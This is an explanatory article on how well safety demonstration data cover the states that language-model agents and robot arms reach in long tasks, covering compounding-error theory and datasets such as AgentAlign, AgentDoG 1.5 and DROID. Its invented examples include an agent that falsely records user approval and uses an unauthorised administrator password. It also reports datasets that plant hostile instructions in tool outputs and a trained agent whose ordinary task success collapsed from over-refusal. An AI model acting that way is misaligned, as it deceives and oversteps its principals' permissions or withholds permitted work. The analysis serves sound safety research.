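# Coverage of safety demonstration data in long tasks by language-model agents and robots

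## What is safety demonstration data, and what would it mean for it to cover a rollout?

Safety demonstration data are recorded examples of an expert acting well where acting badly would do harm. The expert may be a person, a planning program or a stronger AI model. Developers use the examples to train a second system to behave the same way. That system may be a robot or a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a file system or a web browser. Somebody chooses which situations to record, but the trained system then acts on its own, often for many steps, in situations that result partly from its earlier actions. Coverage is the degree to which the recorded situations include those the system encounters.

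In one invented example, an office agent is moving a company's shared drive to a new storage service. The first 38 steps go well, step 39 returns a permission error for one folder, and the agent has to respond at step 40. A file it has already copied contains an administrator's password that would get it past the error, but nobody has authorised it to use the password. In another invented example, a robot arm clearing a table has picked up a mug, which has slipped in the gripper and now hangs by its rim a few centimetres from a wine glass. If the arm continues its planned swing, it will probably knock the glass over.

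### Policies, states and rollouts

A policy is a trained model that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. For the office agent, an action is some written reasoning followed by a tool call, and for the arm it is a small movement. The arm's policy may be a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A rollout is a run in which a policy acts step by step in an environment. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task.

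The state is everything the next action depends on, and it differs a good deal between agents and robots. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state of a language-model agent at step t as the whole observable history: the initial prompt, the previous t − 1 actions, and their t − 1 results. At step 40, the office agent's state contains 39 of its own actions and 39 tool results, the last of which is the error. Suppose that at step 12 the agent falsely wrote in its running plan that the user had approved full access to the drive. That sentence stays in the context and can influence every later action. If the expert never wrote such a sentence, no demonstration contains the agent's state or shows what to do next, even if the drive's files exactly match those in a demonstration.

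History matters less for a robot's physical situation. If the mug hangs at a given angle and the glass stands in a given place, it hardly matters how they got there. But the robot can observe that situation only through its sensors, and a mug about to fall can look much like a firmly held one on the arm's camera. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can give evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

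Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the system needs to know to choose a safe action, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. For example, two transcripts of the file migration could show the same progress, with the same files moved and the same files left, but in one of them the user asked at step 3 that nobody open the legal department's folders. The right response to a locked legal folder may then differ between the two.

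### How long rollouts now are

It is hard to say how large T has become, because the headline figures measure something else. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes their "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take over the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about 50 minutes for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

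These are hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they measure a task's difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The 27-hour figure therefore can't be converted into a number of steps. It is still relevant to coverage because METR counts only coherent units of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Later states in such a task depend heavily on earlier actions.

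Agents succeed less often in everyday use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. These results need not conflict with METR's, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and real research often is not. On either set of figures, forty steps is probably a modest length for a rollout, and many long attempts fail, which matters for coverage if the demonstrations are all successes.

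### Whose states and whose actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It trains a policy, the learner, to assign higher probability to the actions an expert took in the states along the expert's trajectories. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Behaviour cloning minimises the learner's average error over states drawn from d_expert, the distribution of states the expert's policy visits. Once deployed, the learner visits states according to its own distribution, d_learner. The difference between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. It can grow over a rollout as the learner's errors lead it to unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. This effect is known as compounding error.

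Reinforcement learning works without demonstrated actions. The learner acts, the environment or a grader returns a reward, and training makes the actions that earned higher rewards more likely. Agents often receive only one reward, at the end of the trajectory, based, for example, on whether the final code passes its tests.

Data are on-policy if their states come from the learner's own rollouts and off-policy if the states come from some other policy. These terms describe only the source of the states, not whose actions the learner should copy. Li and colleagues treat the source of states and the source of actions as separate choices when they compare training methods. Behaviour cloning takes both from the expert, and reinforcement learning takes both from the learner. In on-policy distillation, the learner acts and a stronger model scores each token the learner writes, which applies the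 expert's judgement to the learner's states. In DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm that Li and colleagues adapt to language-model agents, the learner and expert take turns acting, and the expert provides the right action for every state they reach.

A safety demonstration therefore need not come from an expert's own run. Someone can stop the office agent at step 40 and write down what it should do next, which gives a one-step demonstration in a state the agent reached by itself.

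### Kinds of safety demonstration

The simplest kind of safety demonstration is a refusal. The expert declines when a user tells the office agent to copy a colleague's private mail along with the shared drive, or tells the arm to set the wine glass on a hot stove. In a second kind, the expert asks for confirmation. At the locked folder, it writes to the folder's owner before doing anything else, or it pauses the arm and asks whether someone could move the glass. In a third kind, the expert finishes the whole task safely, for example by checking each copied file before deleting the original, or by carrying every dish on a wide path around the glass. The last kind is recovery. The demonstration starts after the agent has used the password, and the expert stops, tells the user and reverses the changes it can. With the arm, the demonstration starts after the mug has slipped, and the expert lowers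 the mug on the side away from the glass and takes a fresh grip.

These demonstrations occur at different points in a trajectory, which affects how easy they are to collect. A refusal often comes at the first step, when the state contains little more than the request. Recovery has to begin in a bad state, and a competent expert seldom gets into one. Somebody has to create that state on purpose, for example by tilting the mug in the gripper, or take it from a run that went wrong. The expert also can't simply resume the task from there. Gao and colleagues observe that a failure may leave a robot where its original plan cannot continue, so it needs a way to recover, stop safely or get help.

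### Two definitions of coverage

The distribution of states in the training data, d_data, may differ from d_expert. Li and colleagues trained their supervised baseline only on expert trajectories whose final code passed its tests. Such a filter removes runs that went wrong and never recovered. Recovery data shift the distribution the other way by adding states that the expert would rarely visit.

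On the strict definition, the data cover the learner if every state it can reach has some probability in the data:

d_learner(s) > 0 implies d_data(s) > 0, for every state s.

Coverage fails if the demonstrations never include a slipped grasp and the deployed arm sometimes slips. But this is a weak test, because a single slipped grasp among a million recorded moments would be enough to pass it.

The graded definition asks how badly the data under-represent any state. It requires a number C such that

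d_learner(s) ≤ C × d_data(s), for every state s.

Reinforcement learning theorists call C a concentrability coefficient. It is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose slipped grasps make up one in 10,000 of the demonstrated states and one in 50 of the states the deployed arm reaches. The ratio for those states is 200, so C is at least 200.

C is useful because it limits how much worse the learner can do in deployment than on its training data. If the learner's average imitation error on the data is ε, its average error on the states it reaches in deployment is at most C × ε, because no state is more than C times as frequent there as in the data. If the arm gets every slipped grasp wrong and everything else right, its error on the data is only 0.01%. In deployment its error is 2%, which is 200 times as high, and all of the errors happen when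 a mug is about to drop.

For language-model agents, the strict definition gives odd answers that depend on whether it is applied to the expert's distribution or to its recorded data. If the expert is a language model, its distribution covers almost everything in principle, because it assigns some tiny probability to nearly any string of words, including the false sentence at step 12. The transcripts recorded from that expert still cover almost nothing in practice, because a finite set will rarely contain the same 39-action history, word for word, that a deployed agent produces.

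The graded definition does better, and it also brings out why length matters. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever took it, so its probabilities cancel, and the ratio of learner to expert for a whole history is the product of the ratios for the separate actions:

d_learner(s) / d_expert(s) = product over earlier steps k of π_learner(a_k | s_k) / π_expert(a_k | s_k),

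where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. If the learner was just 10% more likely than the expert to take each of the 39 actions it took, the ratio at step 40 is 1.1 to the power of 39, or about 41. Over 200 actions it would be around 190 million.

Numbers like that are a reason not to treat each exact history as its own state. Applying the definition to real agents requires grouping similar states, such as all permission errors during a migration, and comparing frequencies between groups. Choosing the groups is a measurement question, and the choice can hide what a safety audit is meant to find. For example, grouping by task progress would put the transcript with the legal department's folders in the same group as the one without them.

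### What can be missing

A dataset can lack the task altogether. The office agent's demonstrations might all concern email and calendars, and the arm's might all concern stacking boxes. A dataset can also include the task but lack some of the states that arise along the way. It might show many migrations, but always from an account with rights to every folder, and many tables being cleared, but always with a firm grip. Finally, the data may lack the hazard, meaning something in the surroundings that can turn a wrong action into harm. The expert might have encountered permission errors in the middle of a migration, but never with an administrator's password within reach, and might have dealt with slipped mugs, but only over an empty table.

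These gaps need different remedies. More varied instructions will add missing tasks, but they will not produce a slipped grasp if the expert never slips. Hazards are the hardest to find because they may not appear in the history until the harm is done. For example, a robot arm's images will not show a glass that is outside the camera's view.

Demonstrations can include every element of a situation separately without covering the situation itself. Suppose one set of demonstrations shows a robot arm pouring water into glasses, and another shows it recovering slipped boxes. The data include both glasses and slips, but a slip beside a glass still has zero probability in the data. The learner may manage to combine the two lessons, but that would be generalisation, and the data would still not cover a slip beside a glass.

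### Coverage and the quality of the action

The ratio C accounts only for states, and the data can cover a state well while showing the wrong action in it. For example, an expert might run into a locked folder in a hundred migrations and use the administrator's password each time to finish the job. The data would then cover the agent's situation at step 40 well, but behaviour cloning would teach the agent to reliably take the same harmful action. Filtering by results may not remove these demonstrations, because all hundred would pass a test that checks only whether every file arrived.

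The two problems can go into one inequality. Measure ε as the average probability that the learner's action departs from the expert's. Then, over the states the learner reaches,

rate of unsafe actions ≤ rate at which the expert's own action there would be unsafe + C × ε.

More demonstrations of locked folders can reduce C, but they don't change the first term if the expert keeps using the password. Correcting the expert's action in those hundred runs reduces the first term, but it doesn't help a robot arm whose demonstrations never included a slipped mug.

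## Why does a model leave the situations it was shown?

Compounding error begins when a learner's mistake becomes part of the input to its next decision. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from a human driver how to stop at a yellow light. The driver watches the light and the pedestrians, but in the recordings the driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the car learns to rely on it. No demonstration shows the driver braking for no reason and then releasing the brake. If the car later brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking action, and it keeps braking.

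The office agent's false sentence at step 12 can have the same effect, because it makes an unauthorised action look approved, and that action then becomes part of the history too. Researchers still use this explanation for both robots and language models. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) applies it to robots, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies it to web agents that learn from a stronger model's transcripts.

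### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

Over one expert run of T steps, the learner disagrees with the expert εT times on average, so the chance that it disagrees at least once is at most εT. As long as it agrees, it stays on the expert's path and incurs the same cost as the expert. After a disagreement, the training data provide no guarantee about where it goes, and at worst the run has a cost of 1 at every step, or T in total. The average extra cost is therefore at most εT × T.

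If a learner has a chance ε = 0.01 of making its first error at each step and cannot recover, every step from that error onwards has a cost of 1, while the expert never incurs a cost. The chance that the learner has erred by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Over 50 steps, it errs in 39.5% of runs, and summing this chance over every step gives an expected cost of about 10.9. Over 100 steps, the expected cost is about 37.2, or 3.4 times as much for a run twice as long. If only the steps with errors had a cost, the expected costs would be 0.5 and 1.0.

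The cost grows a little less than fourfold because a run's total cost can't exceed its number of steps, and most runs have already failed by step 100. The same limit makes the bound uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, because εT² is then at least T. With ε = 0.01, this happens at 100 steps.

At 50 steps the bound allows an extra cost of 25, more than twice the 10.9 in the example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some learners reach this bound, because the extra cost depends on when the errors happen. A learner with the same average ε could fail on the first step in half of all runs and agree with the expert everywhere else. Its extra cost would be 50 in those runs, or 25 on average. They also cite a case from sequence prediction, where a model learns to predict each output from the correct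 previous one. With ε = 0.01, their formula gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps when the model must predict from its own outputs instead.

### What happens after an error

Much depends on whether the learner recovers from an error. A robot arm can sometimes return to a demonstrated state, for example by putting a mug down and gripping it again. A language-model agent can never return to one exactly, because the error stays in its history. It may still act well after the error, and researchers can test whether it does.

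Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers in the history with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models held their accuracy better over a long, correct history, but a history full of errors still lowered it.

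This effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. That is good news, since today's agents generally reason first. But the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. An agent halfway through a file migration can't ignore its earlier actions, because they have changed the drive. The kind of step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family could keep a counter that only had to go up by one each turn, whereas keeping a running total had failed.

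*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests recovery more directly. Two models each took the next action from 191 partial transcripts that contained a failed tool call. The original model corrected the call 27.2% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 41.4% of the time. If those rates held at every later step, an error would last about 3.7 steps for the original model and 2.4 for the trained one. In the example with ε = 0.01, the expected number of steps spent in error would then be 1.7 for the original model and 1.1 for the trained one over 50 steps, and 3.5 and 2.3 over 100. Doubling the task's length would therefore roughly double the number of steps spent in error.

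But the rates may well not hold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that a constant, independent chance of error is a useful starting assumption that real runs often violate. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered.

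A few permanent errors are enough to bring back the quadratic growth. Suppose one error in twenty is permanent and the learner corrects the rest at the 41.4% rate. Over 50 steps, the permanent errors add about 0.6 to the expected cost and the others add about 1.1. Over 1,000 steps, these figures rise to about 213 and 23.

Harmful actions are probably harder to recover from than failed tool calls. A failed call usually returns an error message, but if the office agent uses the administrator's password, the tool reports success. Some harm is also permanent, such as a broken glass or a deleted file with no backup. Permanent harm also limits DAgger, whose bound grows only linearly with T if the expert could quickly recover from any single wrong action.

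### When longer runs need not cost more

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much a given number of demonstrations can reduce the chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss, the usual training loss for language models. At each step, it penalises the learner by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, the penalties depend on the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire runs at once. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that

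J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, N is the number of policies that training chooses among, and R is the most that a run can cost in total. (They state it in terms of rewards, which makes no difference here.) The length of the run does not appear.

The proof avoids the switch from the expert's states to the learner's. The learner and the expert visit the same states until the first step on which they disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's runs, which are the training data. Ross and Bagnell's argument instead multiplies the error per step by T to get the chance of any disagreement, which can greatly overstate that chance.

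The result depends on several assumptions:

- The total cost of a run must have a fixed limit. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with length.
- The policies must share parameters across steps, as they do when one network chooses every action. Training a separate policy for each step brings in another factor of T.
- The set of policies must include the expert's own policy.
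- The expert must be deterministic. If it acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. With a random expert and costs at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the length of a task while giving the learner the same network design as the expert. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length between 50 and 500 steps made little difference to how far the learner fell short of the expert, and longer runs helped slightly in the game. But a small language model trained to close brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the more complex policy needed to imitate an expert on longer bracket sequences.

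Language-model agents satisfy some of the theorem's assumptions, since they choose among discrete tokens and the same network makes every choice. R stays at 1 if harm counts once per run, for example when measuring whether the agent leaked a password. The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is doubtful. A person who recorded the file migration may have asked a colleague about the locked folder, and no policy that sees only the transcript could reproduce what the person then did. A small model may also be unable to imitate a much stronger one, and a language-model expert usually acts partly at random. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations are an unfiltered sample of the expert's runs, but Li and colleagues trained their baseline only on runs that passed the tests. Finally, it assumes that the learner will receive the same mix of tasks as the expert.

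Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners whose available policies do not include the expert's. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the two are identical. In some problems with runs of T steps, the best available policy is within a distance d of the expert, but training with log loss finds one whose distance is of order dT. If d is 0.001, the learned policy's distance over a 500-step run could be around 0.5, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that, in general, no training loss that sums errors over the steps can avoid a factor of order T. A different statistical method can avoid it, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

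The coverage ratio can also include the dependence on length. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) considers models that learn single steps and then must chain them. It bounds the error over a whole chain by the single-step error times a coverage factor. This factor equals T, the number of steps in the chain, even when the chain uses every kind of step in the same proportions as in training. The paper also proves that, in general, no bound of this type can avoid depending on T.

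### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. They assume unlimited data to separate these questions from dataset size.

In the easy regime, the set of policies includes the expert's, so with enough data ε falls to zero and behaviour cloning works. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time all fell in this regime, and that behaviour cloning did very well on them. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with compounding error.

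In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, so some error remains, but the expert visits every state that the learner will reach at least occasionally. The coverage ratio C from the graded definition is then finite, and the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of

T × C × u × ε and εT²,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 50, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, a coverage ratio of 5 lowers the bound from 25 to 2.5. A ratio of 200, as for the slipped mugs in the earlier example, doesn't lower it at all. Coverage improves this guarantee only while C × u is less than T. If a simulator is available, Spencer and colleagues can do better by running the learner in it and reweighting the recorded demonstrations to match the states it visits.

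In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and reaches states that the expert never visits, which makes C infinite. In the worst case, the learner cannot avoid error of order εT² unless it can get more demonstrations from the expert.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that many practical problems are in the Goldilocks regime. This seems less likely to hold for safety. Ordinary demonstrations of clearing a table may well include most of the arm positions a learner will reach, but a careful expert may never let a mug slip beside a glass. The same dataset could then be in the Goldilocks regime for finishing the task and in the hard regime for avoiding accidents.

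### Why robots can do worse

A robot's movements are usually continuous quantities, such as the speed of a joint, so a learner can be very close to the expert's movement everywhere without ever matching it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which the average distance from the expert's action shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the learner's action still differs from the expert's 100% of the time. This mismatch rate means ε = 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The result of Foster and colleagues also fails here, because it too relies on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly.

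Error can still grow exponentially with the length of a run when it is measured as distance. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that look easy because the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast. For any learner restricted to similarly simple policies, the error in use over T steps can be at least on the order of 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. More data still reduce the error, but keeping it constant as runs get longer can take exponentially more demonstrations.

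A model leaves the situations it was shown because of a gap in what the demonstrations cover. Suppose two robots have identical demonstrations because neither expert ever drifts sideways in the part of the task that matters. One robot needs a push to the left to correct a sideways drift, and the other needs a push to the right, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which robot it has. Leaving the drift alone isn't safe either, because both robots are stable when nobody acts on them, but the expert actions the learner must copy remove part of that stability. Small errors elsewhere in the task start the drift, and whatever single smooth response the learner adopts, the drift grows on one of the two robots.

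This holds for any learning method that sees only the expert's data, even if it knows the cost function. More complex policies can avoid the problem in this particular construction. In simulation, better results came from diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, and from policies that carry out several movements before looking again. If the system may be unstable, so that small deviations grow by themselves, no policy can avoid exponential error in general without further interaction. A robot balancing a tray on one finger is an example of an unstable system.

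Behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread widely and smoothly enough around its path and the expert's actions keep the system stable. The error in use is then at most the training error times a factor that grows linearly with T, plus a small term for gaps at the edge of the data. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can produce that spread. A thousand nearly identical recordings of the arm's ideal path would lack it, so this limit on the error would not apply even if the learner reproduced them accurately.

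Some vision-language-action models turn movements into tokens, which puts them between the two cases. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse robots whose movements have been rounded to a fixed set of values. Log loss then works much as it does for text, but each movement carries a rounding error that more data cannot remove. They prove that the resulting loss in performance grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly from state to state. Dividing each movement into equal intervals tends to preserve that smoothness. A learned set of movements may not preserve it, and can lead to a large loss in performance even though its rounding errors on the demonstrations are small.

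### Low average error and rare harm

Suppose that safety-critical states make up one in 10,000 of the expert's steps, and that the learner is right 99% of the time everywhere else. Its error rate on held-out demonstrations is 1.00% if it handles every critical state correctly and 1.01% if it gets them all wrong. A test on 10,000 held-out steps has a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points, ten times that difference. Yet a learner that gets every critical state wrong would do harm in about one in a hundred 100-step runs, even if it never left the expert's state distribution.

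Errors can also occur at the moments that matter most. Spencer and colleagues observe that errors concentrate unevenly when a learner relies on a feature such as its previous action. If a driver switches between throttle and brake once every 100 steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the driver on 99% of the recorded steps, so ε is again 0.01. But if that policy started on the throttle and drove by itself, it would never brake for a red light.

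For language models, the average usually runs over tokens, which makes this worse. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* notes that standard cloning on full responses weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the action or to filler in the reasoning before it. If the office agent writes 400 tokens at the locked folder, only a handful may determine whether it uses the password or asks the owner.

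Error on held-out demonstrations predicts ordinary performance in some cases but not in others. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, held-out log loss closely tracked the learner's reward. In Simchowitz and colleagues' system, held-out loss fell during training while the learner's own runs got worse.

Bounds on expected cost have a related weakness, because they depend on how the costs are scaled. Suppose that destroying the legal department's files is 10,000 times as bad as wasting a step. The quadratic bound requires each step to cost at most 1, so destroying the files is scaled to cost 1 and wasting a step to cost 0.0001. But the bound assumes that any disagreement with the expert could lead to the maximum cost at every remaining step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, it gives the same limit of 25 for an agent that only wastes steps and for one that sometimes destroys the files.

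## What do existing safety datasets show, and what do they leave out?

Published safety datasets for language-model agents are mostly synthetic, meaning that a language model writes the tasks and often the tool outputs. Robot datasets are mostly recordings of people steering a real arm by remote control (teleoperation), and few were made mainly for safety. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their safety training data, which may differ from these open datasets.

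### Refusals and finished tasks

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 18,749 examples to teach agents which requests to refuse. They listed 64 kinds of misuse, such as phishing and ransomware, and had a language model propose sequences of one to five actions that could carry them out. After manual review, 240 sequences remained. A model then wrote harmful requests for each sequence and harmless requests that call for the same actions. For example, an agent might search the web, edit files and post online either to plagiarize or to do ordinary publicity work.

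For the expert behaviour, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral-Large carried out the harmless tasks step by step with 86 simulated tools. The researchers also added 4,010 multi-step examples from two existing tool-use datasets. None of the histories came from the three small models they then trained, so the data are entirely off-policy.

Those models did learn to refuse. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful requests, Ministral-8B went from refusing none to refusing 79.5%, and the other two reached 85.8% and 88.6%. But when the trained models didn't refuse, they still scored between 47% and 51% at completing the harmful task. Before training, these scores ranged from 46% to 67%, and one model's score was slightly higher after training. The comparison is rough because each trained model failed to refuse only 20 to 36 requests, and those may be the ones that look most innocent.

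Still, the result fits the way Zhang and colleagues built the data. In their setup, the agent is given an instruction and a set of tools, and chooses whether to execute or refuse. The expert's refusals respond to the request itself, and the longer histories they generated all come from harmless tasks that Mistral-Large carried out. The data therefore contain no examples of the expert stopping partway through a task because something had gone wrong. At step 40 of the file migration, the office agent has an acceptable request and has completed 39 steps. The most similar examples in the data are much shorter, and the expert continues in all of them.

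Earlier datasets, such as ToolAlign (2024), left out more. ToolAlign took its requests from existing tool-use data and from red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Its tools came mainly from an online marketplace where most tools only retrieve information. Zhang and colleagues criticise ToolAlign for overlooking "write operations", actions that change something, such as sending an email or downloading software. They had tried the same marketplace before building their own tools.

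Their results suggest that this omission matters. Before any extra training, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 96.4% of the malicious requests in ToolSword, a benchmark that mostly asks for harmful information, but only 21.6% of those in AgentHarm, which ask for harmful actions. More examples of refusing to give harmful information would mostly teach the model what it already does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this with a paired test in a simulated financial system. Given identical prompts and rules, some models followed the rules when they could only write text but broke them once they had tools.

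AgentAlign includes write operations, but its tools only simulate their effects. The paper prints the code for only one tool, an image generator, which returns a success message for any valid call. If most of the other tools work this way, the agent will rarely encounter problems such as a locked folder or a half-finished transfer.

### Risks planted partway through a task

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, puts risks into the middle of tasks. For each trajectory, its data generator samples a risk source (such as a corrupted tool result), a failure mode (such as an action beyond the agent's permissions) and a type of harm (such as a leak of private data). It also samples a set of tools and sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely. A planning model outlines the task and chooses where the risk enters, and a language model writes the whole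 interaction, including the user's messages and the tools' replies. Automatic checks then remove malformed or implausible trajectories. The resulting pool covers 5,973 tools and tool servers, 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 types of harm.

Some risks appear in this pool much more often than others. The researchers remove some examples from common categories where necessary and keep valid rare cases, without forcing equal numbers. They call this soft balancing. They track single categories as well as the 15 × 21 × 11 = 3,465 possible combinations, although many of these combinations probably make little sense.

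Balancing the categories in a dataset doesn't make its states match those a deployed agent reaches. For example, permission errors could be common in the data but appear only at step 5 of short tasks, after a history that another model wrote. The coverage ratio C could then still be very large for a permission error at step 40 that follows the agent's own false note at step 12.

This work produced two training sets. The first has about 1,000 examples and trains a judge, a model that reads a whole trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe. The second trains an agent to act. For this set, the generator writes a harmless task, then plants a risk in the user's request, a tool description, a tool call or a tool's reply. A model writes the safe response, which should reject the planted instruction and still finish the legitimate part of the task where possible. The generator produced 32,787 pairs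 of trajectories, and 28,705 remained after the judge checked the safe versions. The researchers mixed in 50,000 ordinary tool-use trajectories so that the agent wouldn't refuse too readily.

These data are closer than AgentAlign's to what the office agent needs, because when a risk appears in a tool's reply, the expert has to respond after the task has begun. The trajectories are still fairly short. ATBench, a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories from the same kind of generator, averages 9.01 turns per trajectory. The agent's training used at most 16,384 tokens of any example.

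The judge's filter also removes demonstrations of recovery from unsafe actions, which long tasks need. *AgentDoG 1.5* counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and one of the filter's tests is whether the agent avoided executing unsafe tool calls. If the office agent used the administrator's password, realised its mistake, told the user and reversed the changes, the trajectory would fail this test even though it would be a good demonstration of recovery.

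Training on the filtered data made Qwen3.5-4B safer on several benchmarks. Its score for completing AgentHarm's harmful tasks fell from 57.5% to 20.3%. On AgentDyn, which plants hostile instructions in tool outputs, the attack success rate fell from 12.1% to 1.0%. But the agent's success rate on AgentDyn's ordinary tasks without attacks also fell from 49.4% to 6.1%. Training on the harmless data alone lowered it to 25.0%. An agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker few chances, so the drop in successful attacks is weak evidence that it learned to handle hostile instructions.

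Judges can learn from a wider range of dangerous states than acting agents. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, had a language model write more than 20,000 safe and unsafe trajectories and used them only to train a judge. The judge learns to label an unsafe action, whereas an agent trained by behaviour cloning on the same trajectory would learn to repeat it. The unsafe trajectories could become safety demonstrations if someone cut each one at the bad step, or just after it, and wrote a better continuation. As it stands, the dataset can affect an acting agent only indirectly, for example when the judge filters the agent's training data.

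### What robot datasets keep and throw away

For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) had 50 people steer robot arms through 86 kinds of task in 564 scenes. For each run, they recorded the camera images, the state of the arm, the operator's commands and a written instruction. The dataset has 76,000 successful runs lasting 350 hours in total, or about 17 seconds each. At 15 commands a second, each run has roughly 250 steps, so T is large even though the tasks are brief.

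The operators also marked whether each run succeeded. Khazatsky and colleagues released the failed runs, about 16,000 of them, but didn't count them in the dataset's stated size. The mark covers only task success, so it wouldn't distinguish a run in which the mug passed well clear of the glass from one in which the mug brushed against the glass.

*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots. Only about 12,000 include touch data, which can reveal a slipping grip that a camera misses.

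*RoboMIND* (2024) has 107,000 trajectories and a further 5,000 failed ones, which it suggests using to train failure detectors or reward models. In one failure, the operator had apparently triggered the gripper by accident. A trained policy doesn't make this kind of manual slip and may fail in quite different states.

A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), finds that most robot datasets are still strongly biased towards successful expert runs, and that developers often discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely. Open X-Embodiment combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, but if each contributor has left out accidents, the pool will lack them too. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenVLA, the model that most published attack and defence studies use, was trained on 970,000 episodes from this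 pool.

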